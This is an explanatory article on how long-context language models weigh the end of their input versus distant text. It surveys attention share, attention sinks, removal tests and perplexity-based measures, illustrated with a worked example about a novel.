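# How much a long-context language model depends on the end of its input

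## What it means for an answer to depend on nearby text

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting it one piece at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel or the source code of a large program at once, but they do not necessarily use all of it. Researchers have often found that the last part of a long input affects the answer more than the rest does. The size of this effect, and whether it does any harm, depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

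### Tokens, windows and loss

Models work on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. How text is divided varies by model and language. In an example from IBM's *What is a context window?*, a Telugu translation has far fewer characters than its English equivalent but over seven times as many tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, including its own response, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and even 10 million, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million.

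A novel of 120,000 tokens fills about an eighth of such a window. It would run to about 300 pages, by Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens make about 500. Suppose the novel has thirty chapters of 4,000 tokens each, and the question "Where did Jonas bury the money?" follows the last page. The answer, "under the mill", is in chapter 2.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, its log-probability. With the sign reversed this is the loss, and its unit is the nat:

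loss = −ln p

A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 nats, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of about 3 nats. A difference of 2 nats means one probability is about 7.4 times the other. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss over an enormous amount of text.

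### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another. Each position compares itself with itself and with every earlier position, and the comparison with position j yields a score sⱼ. A function known as softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

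wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Attention weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vectors go through a further transformation, and the position takes in their weighted average. The model computes attention weights anew for each input, unlike its learned weights, which are fixed after training. Because attention weights sum to one, giving more weight to the last chapters leaves less for chapter 2.

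The budget is only a rough guide to influence. A model has dozens of layers, each with many heads (parallel copies of the attention step), so any single figure for the attention on chapter 2 is an average over many heads. Drawing on earlier work, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that raw weights also leave out what the further transformation does to a vector. If the transformation shrinks a vector to almost nothing, even a heavy weight on it has little effect. Chapter 2 can also affect the answer indirectly, without any attention from the final position. A position in chapter 20 may pick up information from chapter 2 in an early layer, and the final position may draw on chapter 20 in a later one. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have another indirect path, because they can copy the fact into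 their notes and answer from those.

### Where nearby text begins

Proximal text is the final portion of the input, just before the answer begins. Distant text is everything before it. The model has no built-in boundary between the two, so each study sets its own. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NExtLong*, a method for building long training documents, count the last third of the input as proximal when they compare how models spread their attention. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, use a stretch of 4,096 tokens. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, arrive at the last 96 tokens, partly because the windows they tried on long documents were 32 tokens, then 96, then 160, and so on.

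In the novel, the last third starts at chapter 21, the last 4,096 tokens cover about one chapter, and the last 96 tokens cover the question and the novel's final few sentences. Chapter 2 is distant under all three definitions, but chapter 27 is nearby under the first only. Two studies could therefore examine the same model, answering from the same passage in chapter 27, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it relies on nearby text.

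The question usually comes at the end of the input. A model that ignored the last 96 tokens of this input would see the novel but not the question. A model therefore has to depend on the end to some extent, and a score of zero on any measure of that dependence would be bad.

### Three routes to one right answer

Suppose that three models all reply "under the mill". One takes the answer from chapter 2. Another guesses from a recap in chapter 27, where Jonas's sister goes over the family's past and keeps returning to the mill without mentioning any money. The last met the novel in its training data and would give the same reply with no book in front of it; Anthropic uses the term parametric memory for such knowledge, because it resides in the model's weights, or parameters. All three get full marks, and accuracy alone cannot tell them apart. Edits to the input can:

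| Edit to the input | Reads chapter 2 | Guesses from the recap | Remembers the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mill | mill | mill |
| Delete chapter 2 | no good answer | mill | mill |
| Delete the recap | mill | no good answer | mill |
| Change "mill" to "well" in chapter 2 only | well | mill | mill |
| Rename every person and place | new name | new name | old name, or no answer |

Benchmark builders already use the last of these edits. HELMET, a suite of long-context tests that Gao and colleagues use to evaluate their models, replaces the names of characters and other entities in its questions about novels, though a model might still recognise the plot.

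Real models don't fit the table neatly, because they can mix the routes. A model that can draw on either chapter 2 or the recap may answer just as well when a tester deletes one of them, and only deleting both will expose the dependence. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, found this problem with a method that scores each sentence of an answer by how much less likely it becomes without its sources. Prior knowledge and redundant evidence both weaken the signal, and it was weakest on short-answer questions, where the scoring model could answer from memory. So if an answer stays the same after a deletion, that is poor evidence that the model ignored the deleted passage. A changed answer is better evidence of dependence, though deleting a passage also shortens the input and shifts everything after it, which can affect the answer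 too.

### Access, use, bias and reasoning

Someone who complains that a model relies too much on nearby text may mean any of four things.

The complaint may be about access, meaning the model's ability to report a distant fact when asked. The question about Jonas's money tests access, provided the model can't answer it by guessing or from memory.

It may instead be about use, which means letting the fact change another decision. Suppose Jonas swears in the final chapter that he has never been near the mill, and the question is whether he is telling the truth. A model could correctly say where he buried the money, if asked, and still call him honest because the last pages make him sound honest. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap. Each input opens with a scene, such as a warehouse full of dried beans, and closes with a sentence like "Riley spilled the beans",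 whose familiar sense is wrong for that scene. In the cases where DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the wrong sense without the scene, it could identify the scene 98.9% of the time when asked about it, but including the scene corrected its reading of the sentence only 80.6% of the time. These figures pool inputs with anywhere from almost no filler to about 128,000 tokens of it, so they show a gap between access and use but don't show that distance causes it.

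Recency bias is a tendency to give text near the end more influence than its relevance warrants. Primacy bias is the same tendency towards the start. Identifying recency bias requires a standard for how much influence is warranted, because nearby text is more useful for predicting the next word. Vakilian and colleagues took sequences of up to 7,000 tokens from government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and found that the last 96 tokens were enough to predict the next one in 75–80% of cases. They counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and with a clear lead over the runner-up, so the result excludes hard cases where distant text might have mattered most.

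Qiao and colleagues searched 10,000 government reports, each cut to about 32,000 tokens, for tokens that depend on distant text. A token qualified if Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, predicted it with a loss below 2 nats from the full text and a loss more than 2 nats higher from a local stretch of 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42% of tokens qualified. Another 25.2% also had a loss below 2 nats with the full text, but their loss was even lower with the local stretch alone. Small benefits from distant text are far more common than large ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting tested.

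*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives a rough shape for this decline by comparing intact context with the same words in scrambled order across ten collections of writing and speech. The benefit of having the words in order fell approximately as 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens. On that curve, the total influence of everything between a and 10a tokens back is the integral of c/d, which is c · ln 10 for any a. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back therefore has about as much total influence as the stretch from 10 to 100, although each token in it has about a tenth as much. When influence was expressed in log-probability instead of perplexity, the exponent rose from 1.04 to 1.18, which would make each tenfold band worth about two-thirds of the one before. The measurements stop at around 1,000 tokens. They also rely on language models,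 so they would understate the influence of distant text if those models neglect it.

These averages describe running text, where most words can be predicted from the sentence they are in. They are not a reason to accept a wrong answer about Jonas, because the question after the novel can be answered from one known place, chapter 2. If the final chapter influences the answer more than chapter 2 does, that is recency bias, even though relying on nearby text may be sensible when predicting the next word of a report.

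Reasoning here means the ability to combine several distant facts. For example, working out who could have dug up the money before the fire might require the hiding place from chapter 2, a witness from chapter 9 and the date of the fire from chapter 16. The model needs access to each fact, but that may not be enough. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) finds that reasoning relies on successful retrieval and inherits much of its positional bias from retrieval, so it is easy to mistake a failure to find the facts for a failure to combine them.

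### Five kinds of measurement, and what each requires

Attention share is the fraction of attention weight that falls on a given stretch of the input. A removal test deletes or replaces part of the input and compares the predictions before and after. Gradient influence measures how much the model's output would shift if each input token's vector changed very slightly. A position test places the same evidence at different points in the input and compares accuracy, which is often higher when the evidence is near either end than when it is in the middle. In a conflict test, nearby and distant text support different answers, and the tester records which answer the model gives.

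Attention weights and gradients are internal to the model, so measuring them requires access to its parameters. Meta publishes these for Llama, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep them private for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. Position and conflict tests require only sending text and reading the reply, and He and colleagues ran their comparison of eight models entirely through the providers' interfaces.

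Removal tests work with or without log-probabilities, but are more sensitive with them. A tester can get log-probabilities from the weights or from an interface that returns them for any text the tester chooses. With replies alone, a tester can still delete chapter 2 and see whether the answer changes, but will miss a fall in the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.6 if the model gives its most likely answer both times. Bouke has separate open models score a finished answer with and without its sources, which works no matter who wrote the answer. However, this measures how much the scoring models depend on the sources, and the model that wrote "under the mill" may have reached that answer another way.

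A tester working through an interface also cannot control distance exactly, because providers divide text into tokens differently. The filler that He and colleagues label 128K produced a prompt of about 136,671 tokens on a DeepSeek model and 153,552 on one from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

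## Measuring the share of attention on the last third of the input

Gao and colleagues compared how their models spread attention over long books with how well the models answered questions about the books. Models that answered better gave more attention to the first third of the input, and the best gave the least to the last third. The result comes from only five models, though, and a single token at the start of the input could account for much of it.

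### The first third and the last third

All five models began as Llama-3-8B, which Meta built for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained each one further on about 4 billion tokens, with identical settings, in documents of 128K tokens assembled from short texts. The models differed only in how the team combined those texts. The Standard version used random combinations, three used existing methods (KNN, ICLM and Quest), and the fifth used the team's own method, NExtLong, which puts distracting passages between the parts of a text.

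They then gave the models questions from Longbook QA, a set of questions about novels, and recorded the attention weights in use when the model predicts the last token. If the input has n tokens and token j receives weight wⱼ, the two shares are:

first-third share = Σ wⱼ over j ≤ n/3

last-third share = Σ wⱼ over j > 2n/3

Gao and colleagues treat the share of attention on the first third of the input as a measure of how well the model handles long-range dependence, and the share on the last third as a measure of how much it depends on nearby text. If attention were spread evenly, each share would be 33%. In the novel about Jonas, the first third covers chapters 1 to 10, including the burial in chapter 2.

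| Version | LongQA score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.99 | 62.33 |
| KNN | 32.27 | 64.24 |
| ICLM | 28.17 | 64.04 |
| Quest | 33.82 | 69.13 |
| NExtLong | 37.30 | 82.56 |

LongQA is the part of HELMET that tests question answering on long documents. It combines three sets of questions, one multiple-choice and two scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The recall score covers artificial tasks, such as finding a number hidden in irrelevant text. Both columns average the results at five input lengths from 8K to 128K tokens.

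Among the five versions, those with a larger first-third share scored higher on LongQA. But with only five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The two columns of the table correlate at about 0.90, so almost anything that improved along with recall would also seem to track LongQA. Better training data may have raised both the first-third share and the scores without either causing the other.

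The paper also does not specify which layers and heads the average covers or how it treats the first token, and these choices affect the numbers. It does describe the weights as normalised. Gao and colleagues have released their NExtLong models but list none of the other four versions, so repeating the comparison with other choices would mean training those versions again. Training one took about 15 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

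Neither share accounts for where the evidence is. Chapter 2 is only a tenth of the first third, and a model could raise its first-third share by attending to chapter 7 instead. If the question were about the recap in chapter 27, a low last-third share would be a fault.

### Attention sinks

How the measurement treats the first token matters because many heads give that token most of their attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is often a special marker placed before the text, with no meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that this marker gets almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model.

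Heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the largest. Multiplying these shares by 0.8 gives a minimum for the first token's share of all attention, which is about 37% in the smallest model and 63% in the largest.

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a large sink too. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that in layers 4 to 11 of its 12, 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token input went to the first token. The figure hardly changed when they erased the first token's content and kept only its position signal, but it fell to under 2% when they gave that token the second token's position signal instead. The cause varies between architectures, and they note that some have little or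 no sink.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because a head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and a sink can absorb the spare weight harmlessly. They show this in one head of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. The vector that the head takes from the first token is very small, so attending there changes almost nothing. They argue that without some way to switch heads off, repeated averaging over dozens of layers would make the vectors at different positions too similar. Changing one word of an input to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other positions much more when they removed the first marker.

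Two models can predict text equally well and have very different sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters, some with a marker fixed at the start of every training sequence and some without. Both kinds had a loss of 2.69 on new text, but 91% of heads had a sink in the model with the fixed marker, against 65% in the other, counting any head that gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention. Deleting the marker from the input of the model trained with it raised the loss to 7.56, so a tester should exclude the sink from the calculation but keep the marker in the input. Sinks were also more common after training on longer sequences, and almost absent when the sequences were only 128 tokens long. Later training can also change them. *FocuSFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on long inputs, reports a 529-fold reduction in the attention that goes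 to sinks.

A change in the sink can make a model look less dependent on nearby text even if it reads the text the same way. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.60 on the first token, which is the sink, 0.05 on the rest of the first third, 0.05 on the middle third and 0.30 on the last third. The last third's share could fall because further training raises the sink to 0.70 and shrinks the other weights in proportion. It could also fall because some attention moves from the last chapters to earlier ones while the sink stays the same.

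| | First token | Rest of first third | Middle third | Last third | Last third's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Larger sink | 0.70 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.225 | 75% |
| Attention moves to earlier chapters | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 56% |

A larger attention sink on the first token and a real shift of attention to earlier chapters both lower the last-third share from 30% to 22.5%. The larger sink even looks like the greater improvement on the first-third share, which it raises from 65% to 73.75%, while the real shift raises it to 70%. Excluding the first token from the calculation distinguishes the two changes.

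Adding only 0.44 to the first token's score is enough to enlarge the sink this much. Under the softmax formula, that multiplies the ratio of the first token's weight to the combined weight of all the others by exp(0.44), or about 1.56, which takes it from 0.60/0.40 to 0.70/0.30. If the vector from the first token is close to zero, the head then passes on the same mixture of information from the novel as before, at three-quarters of the strength.

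There is no evidence that this happened to Gao and colleagues' models. All five trained on sequences of the same length, which removes one known cause of different sinks. But a larger sink would produce the same combination of a lower last-third share and a higher first-third share, so the published result doesn't rule it out. Reporting the shares without the first token would help show whether a larger sink explains the result.

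Even with the first token excluded, the result depends on whether you calculate percentages before or after combining the heads. Suppose one head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.018 on the last third, while another has no sink and puts 0.20 on the last third. Without the first token, their last-third shares are 90% and 20%, which average to 55%. Adding the two heads' weights before dividing gives 0.218/1.02, or 21%. Averaging the percentages counts both heads equally, even though the first is almost switched off and the second takes in a great deal of text.

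### Scoring texts instead of models

Two methods for selecting training data also measure attention to distant text, but take precautions against the attention sink. They use one model to compare many texts, assuming that attention reaches further back in a text whose later parts depend on its earlier ones.

*LongAttn*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), works on texts of 32,768 tokens. For each token n, it adds up the attention on everything at least k tokens back, where k is 8,192 and wₙⱼ is the weight that token n gives to token j:

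distant attention of token n = Σ wₙⱼ over j ≤ n − k

A text's dependency strength is the average over all its tokens. The first 8,192 tokens count as zero because nothing lies that far behind them, so the highest possible value is 0.75. A model that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would get about 0.40 (0.75 − 0.25 · ln 4). The boundary between near and distant text moves with each token, whereas Gao and colleagues' thirds are fixed.

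Wu and colleagues use the attention weights from the first layer only. This takes about 1/32 of the computation and avoids the deeper layers, where attention concentrates on the first tokens regardless of their meaning (a pattern called an attention sink). Ran-Milo and colleagues left the first three layers out of their study of GPT-2 because sinks are weaker there.

However, the first layer has a serious limitation because it works on tokens that have not yet taken in anything from their surroundings. In the question about Jonas, the vector at the final position represents only the last token, perhaps a question mark, and contains nothing about Jonas or money. First-layer attention therefore can't show whether a model searches the input for the burial. It may still be good enough for ranking texts, which is all that Wu and colleagues use it for.

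To stop a few tokens with very large weights from inflating the result, they also subtract a penalty for variance among the distant weights. Writing z for the number of standard deviations above the average text, the final score is:

score = z(dependency strength) − 0.5 · z(variance of distant weights)

In *LADM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide each text into 128-token spans and use a 1.1-billion-parameter model to measure how much attention each span gives to earlier ones, sampling every fourth span to save time. They add up this attention for each span, leaving out the first span, which contains the sink, and the four nearest, and giving more weight to spans further back. They then multiply the total by the standard deviation of the span scores, because they regard uneven attention as a sign of rich structure. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, penalise unevenness. The two methods measure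 unevenness at different scales, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they reflect different ideas of what attention to a good long text looks like.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether attention differed between kinds of text that they already knew to be different. They ran the small model on 1,000 samples of 32K tokens, comparing complete documents with samples made by joining shorter texts. Distant spans received more attention in the complete documents, as expected if attention follows real connections. This supports using attention to compare texts, but gives less support to Gao and colleagues' comparison of models, because the sink may differ between models.

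### What an average leaves out

Attention share ignores the size of the vectors, even after correcting for the sink. Suppose the final position gives chapter 30 a total weight of 0.20 and chapter 2 only 0.05, but the vectors it takes from chapter 2 are five times as large. If the vectors within each chapter point in much the same direction, chapter 2 contributes more to the mixture (0.05 × 5 = 0.25) than chapter 30 (0.20), even though attention share alone would make chapter 30 seem four times as important.

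Averaging over heads causes another problem, because heads do different jobs. Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that particular heads are closely tied to retrieval from long inputs. Some are more active when retrieval is better and others when it is worse, and adjusting their strength improves retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose that 20 of them do the retrieval and that training makes each of these move half of its attention from the last third to chapter 2. The average last-third share would fall by 20 × 0.5 / 1,024, or about one percentage point. If every head instead had the larger sink from the example above, the average would fall by 7.5 points. The sink would therefore change the average far more than the retrieval heads would, even though the change in the retrieval heads lets the model find the mill and the sink may have no effect on the answer.

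Gao and colleagues present the lower last-third share as complementary to the higher first-third share, but the two are not independent evidence, because the three shares add up to a fixed total. If the middle third's share stays the same, a five-point rise in the first third's share lowers the last third's by five points.

When the share of attention on the last third falls, the share on the middle could also rise. Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe attention as U-shaped, with too much at the start and end of a text and too little in between. Moving attention from the last third to the middle would flatten the U, while moving it to the first third would make the U more lopsided. Only the move to the middle is likely to help with a question about chapter 15, but the last-third share would fall by the same amount in both cases. The share also doesn't measure any indirect influence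 from chapter 2.

### Whether attention explains an answer

Researchers have also disagreed about whether attention weights can explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that changing a model's attention weights often had little effect on its prediction. If very different weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to say that the original weights explain it. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that such results do not fully rule out an explanatory role. A model may have several ways to reach one answer, so the original weights may have contributed to a prediction even if other weights would also have produced it.

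That exchange mostly concerned models that assign a label to a whole text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested small models that generate text. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information from earlier in a passage, so they raised the attention scores of those tokens in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to them rose by 16–24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, did slightly better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse from 40 onwards. Llama 3.2 3B did worse, though that result comes from two runs.

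The experiment shows that more attention does not always mean better predictions, but we can learn little from it about attention to evidence in a long input. The texts were at most 512 tokens long, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back. They also directed the extra attention at words like "the" and "of". A model might gain nothing from attending to those words but a great deal from attending to the sentence about the mill.

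Among three of the models Dangal and Shakya tested, those that lost less attention over distance retrieved facts better. This seems to contradict their other main argument, that a model's loss of attention over distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts. Compared with a token 5 positions back, one 80 positions back received 92% less attention in GPT-2, 90% less in Llama 3.2 1B and 82% less in OPT-1.3B. In a test that required the model to rank the right name above three wrong ones, the models' success rates at a distance of 80 tokens were 10%, 58.5% and 84%, respectively. Dangal and Shakya describe the gap between Llama and OPT as the opposite of what attention would predict, but OPT kept more of its attention at a distance and also scored higher.

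In the same test, Llama and OPT both did better as the distance grew, even though attention fell, which supports their view. But increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the right name easier to pick out. Three models are also too few to establish a link between attention and retrieval, especially since GPT-2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the other two.

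Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that attention heads affect answers, because retrieval improved when they adjusted particular heads. But they adjusted the strength of those heads, which can change without affecting how each head divides its attention between early and late parts of the input.

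## Removing or replacing distant text and watching the prediction change

A removal test changes the text but not the model. If "under the mill" becomes much less likely without the early chapters, the model was using something in them. The test counts this influence whichever heads and layers carried it, so it includes indirect influence, which attention share leaves out. On ordinary text, researchers have found that models need little context to predict most words but a great deal to predict a few. The result depends on how the tester removes the text, because a novel without its first twenty chapters is an unusual input as well as a less informative one.

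### Scoring one answer with different parts of the novel

The tester fixes an answer, here "under the mill", so the model doesn't have to write anything. The model processes the novel, the question and the answer, and the tester records the log-probability of each answer token given everything before it. The tester then edits the novel, keeps the question and the answer unchanged, and records the log-probabilities again to measure how much the edit changed them.

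Bouke gives two formulas for this. Let c be the source text, divided into K chunks s₁ to s_K, and let y be an answer of |y| tokens. Every probability below also takes in the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The whole-context gap compares the full source with no source:

gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | c) − log p(yₜ | no source)]

The leave-one-chunk-out drop removes each chunk in turn and keeps the largest effect:

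drop(y) = maxₖ (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | c) − log p(yₜ | c without sₖ)]

Together they take K + 2 passes through the model, or 32 if each of the novel's thirty chapters is a chunk. The chunk with the largest drop may also be the passage the answer came from.

Dividing by |y| makes long and short answers comparable, but it dilutes the effect. If "under" and "the" are equally likely with or without chapter 2, and "mill" loses 1.7 nats, the average drop is only 0.57. For one short answer the total is easier to interpret, because e raised to the total is the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a tester gets these totals:

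| Part of the novel in the input | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Last third only | −2.1 | 0.12 |
| First two thirds only | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| None of it | −2.5 | 0.08 |

Removing the first two thirds of the novel lowers the answer's log probability by 1.7 nats, which makes the answer about 5.5 times less likely. Removing the last third lowers it by 0.2 nats, which makes the answer about 1.2 times less likely. For this answer, the model depends mainly on distant text. The question has to stay in all four versions, because deleting it along with the last third would make the answer very unlikely for a reason unrelated to the novel.

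The last row shows why a single difference can be ambiguous. The last third raises the log-probability by 0.4 nats on its own, from −2.5 to −2.1, but by only 0.2 when added to the first two thirds, because the recap in chapter 27 hints at a mill that chapter 2 has already mentioned. The first two thirds raise the log-probability by 1.9 nats alone and by 1.7 when the last third is also present. Averaging the two orders gives 1.8 nats for the distant text and 0.3 for the last third, which add up to the full gap of 2.1.

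Instead of deleting the older tokens, Vakilian and colleagues feed in the whole sequence and block attention to them, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. A tester can also replace the early chapters with chapters from another book, which keeps the length but may introduce conflicting details, such as a second hoard of buried money. Shuffling the words, as Barenholtz did, keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order. If a model gained only a sense of the topic from the early chapters, shuffling them would harm its predictions only a little, and deleting them would do much more harm.

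Any of these edits can also disturb an attention sink. If a tester cuts the start of a text without keeping its opening marker, the predictions may get worse for that reason, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model depends on chapter 1.

### Early removal studies

*How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* (Fathi, 2026) summarises two early results from removal tests, which researchers were running well before models could take in a whole novel. In 2018 Khandelwal and colleagues truncated and scrambled the input to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before transformers. They found that the models used roughly the last 200 tokens, but that word order mattered only in the nearest few dozen. In 2021 Sun and colleagues reported that text more than 2,000 tokens back helped transformers mainly in predicting tokens they could copy from it.

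Also in 2021, O'Connor and Andreas trained transformers on edited contexts so that the edits would be familiar to the model at test time. Even shuffling the words within each sentence, or deleting everything except the nouns, removed less than 15% of the usable information.

In 2022 Cífka and Liutkus introduced context length probing, which scores the same token with more and more of the preceding text. Each added token gets credit for the change it brings:

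credit at distance d = log p(y | last d tokens) − log p(y | last d − 1 tokens)

The credits add up to the total effect of the context, but the method always adds text from the nearest to the furthest. If chapters 2 and 27 both contained the answer, chapter 27 would get nearly all the credit because it is added first. In the example above, the last third would get a credit of 0.4 nats, although removing it from the full novel worsens the prediction by only 0.2 nats.

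### How much context most words need

Vakilian and colleagues also lengthen the context step by step, but stop once the model ranks the right token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. The smallest number of preceding tokens that achieves this is the token's minimum context length. Their finding that 96 tokens are enough in 75–80% of cases uses this measure. The remaining cases form a long tail. In the long documents, the number of cases was roughly inversely proportional to the minimum length raised to a power between 1.5 and 2. With a power of 2, tokens that need about 1,000 tokens of context are a hundredth as common as those that need about 100.

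Because the test uses a threshold, a token can pass even when removing the distant text makes the prediction worse. For example, if the right token has a probability of 0.95 with the full text and 0.5 with only the last 96 tokens, it passes as long as the runner-up's probability is no higher than 0.3, even though the loss has risen by 0.64 nats.

A variant, the distributionally aware minimum context length, does not depend on the correct next token. It is the shortest context that gives next-token predictions close enough to those from the full text, after applying the model's rule for sampling words. The measure of closeness is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and about 0.83 for sets with nothing in common. With a tolerance of 0.2, short contexts are still usually enough, though less often than under the original definition. With a tolerance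 of 0.1, the results spread out much more, and many of the shorter sequences need either very little context or almost all of it. The amount of context a word needs therefore depends on the standard used, and the usual figure of 96 tokens applies to the looser one.

Vakilian and colleagues also tested whether models give distant text too little influence. Their method, TaBoo, compares a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 32 tokens. Where the two differ a lot, TaBoo raises the probability of the tokens that the distant text supports. Across several models, this produced better answers to questions about long texts than ordinary sampling did. Distant text had apparently been improving the predictions, but with less influence than it should have had.

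Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, measured how much worse models predict, on average, without distant text. Kim built small models with two parts, one that stores information about each position and one that reads it to make predictions. Limiting the predicting part to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.32–0.40 nats per token in four such models. In an ordinary transformer, the same limit in every layer raised the loss by 0.36 nats, which increases perplexity from about 17.5 to 25.

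The limit is milder than cutting the text to 64 tokens. In the two-part models, the storing part can still read everything, so a nearby position may hold information from far back. In the ordinary transformer, each of the 12 layers can carry information another 63 positions, so text about 750 tokens back can still affect the prediction. But the limit also blocks the first token, so some of the extra loss could come from losing an attention sink. Kim checked for damage from the blocking itself by replacing distant positions with average values. In the ordinary transformer, this raised the loss by 0.52–0.62 nats, more than blocking did, though an average value may not work as a sink either.

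The average loss could be 0.36 nats even if nearby text were enough to predict most tokens. For example, if four in five tokens lost nothing, the rest would lose 1.8 nats on average. In practice, smaller effects are spread across more tokens, as the context-doubling tests in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* showed.

Benchmark scores provide a cruder removal test. For *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,934 questions about legal cases, company reports, game logs and code, with texts that average about 250,000 tokens. When a text exceeds the token limit, they cut the middle and keep the beginning and end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 16.04 on average with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 24.16 with a limit of 128,000. They conclude that the model uses information from the middle, not only from the beginning and end.

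The rise supports that conclusion, but some of it may come from restored text near the end. If the beginning and end get equal space, just under a third of the restored text falls in the last third of the 128,000-token input. The scores are also low. Even with the longer input, the model got less than 20% on each of the three kinds of question about games, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

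The effect of removing text depends as much on which text is removed as on how much. On 645 of the questions, the testers kept only the 512-token chunks most similar to the question. The same Llama model scored 12.26 with four chunks and 24.47 with 64, compared with 26.25 when given as much text as would fit. Those 64 chunks hold about 33,000 tokens, so most of the text could be removed with only a small drop in score as long as the relevant parts stayed. On the finance questions, providing only the necessary figures and formulas raised the model's average from 35.0 to 65.5. Removing text can take away evidence the model needs, but it can also make the remaining evidence easier to find, and the change in score is the net result of both.

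### Why average loss hides distant evidence

For years, developers supported claims of longer context windows by reporting low perplexity on long texts. Liu and colleagues cite three studies in which this perplexity did not track how well models understood long inputs, although perplexity on short texts does predict performance on short tasks. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) illustrates the problem with Llama 2, which has a window of 4,096 tokens. The model can achieve good perplexity on a long text by predicting each token from only the preceding 4,000 or so, without access to anything earlier.

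Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, examined which tokens' perplexity tracks accuracy on LongEval, a test in which a model must report a number from one line of a long list. Most of the standard reply only repeats the wording of the question, and a model can predict those words without the list. As the list grew longer, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the rest of the reply hardly did.

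The important tokens in ordinary text aren't labeled, so Fang and colleagues find them by subtracting a token's log-probability with a short context from its log-probability with the long one. In LongEval, the difference was above 2 nats for most answer tokens and below 0.5 for most others. This difference alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy. Some of the errors were tokens that distant text made more likely but that were still hard to predict. Also requiring the token to be likely in the full context raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

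Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity on these key tokens only:

LongPPL = exp(average loss on key tokens, with the full context)

Fang and colleagues use one reference model to select the key tokens, then score every tested model on those tokens. They report a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL on government reports and scores on LongBench, a collection of long-context tasks. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with those scores. They also use the change in prediction when distant text is removed to give key tokens more weight in training.

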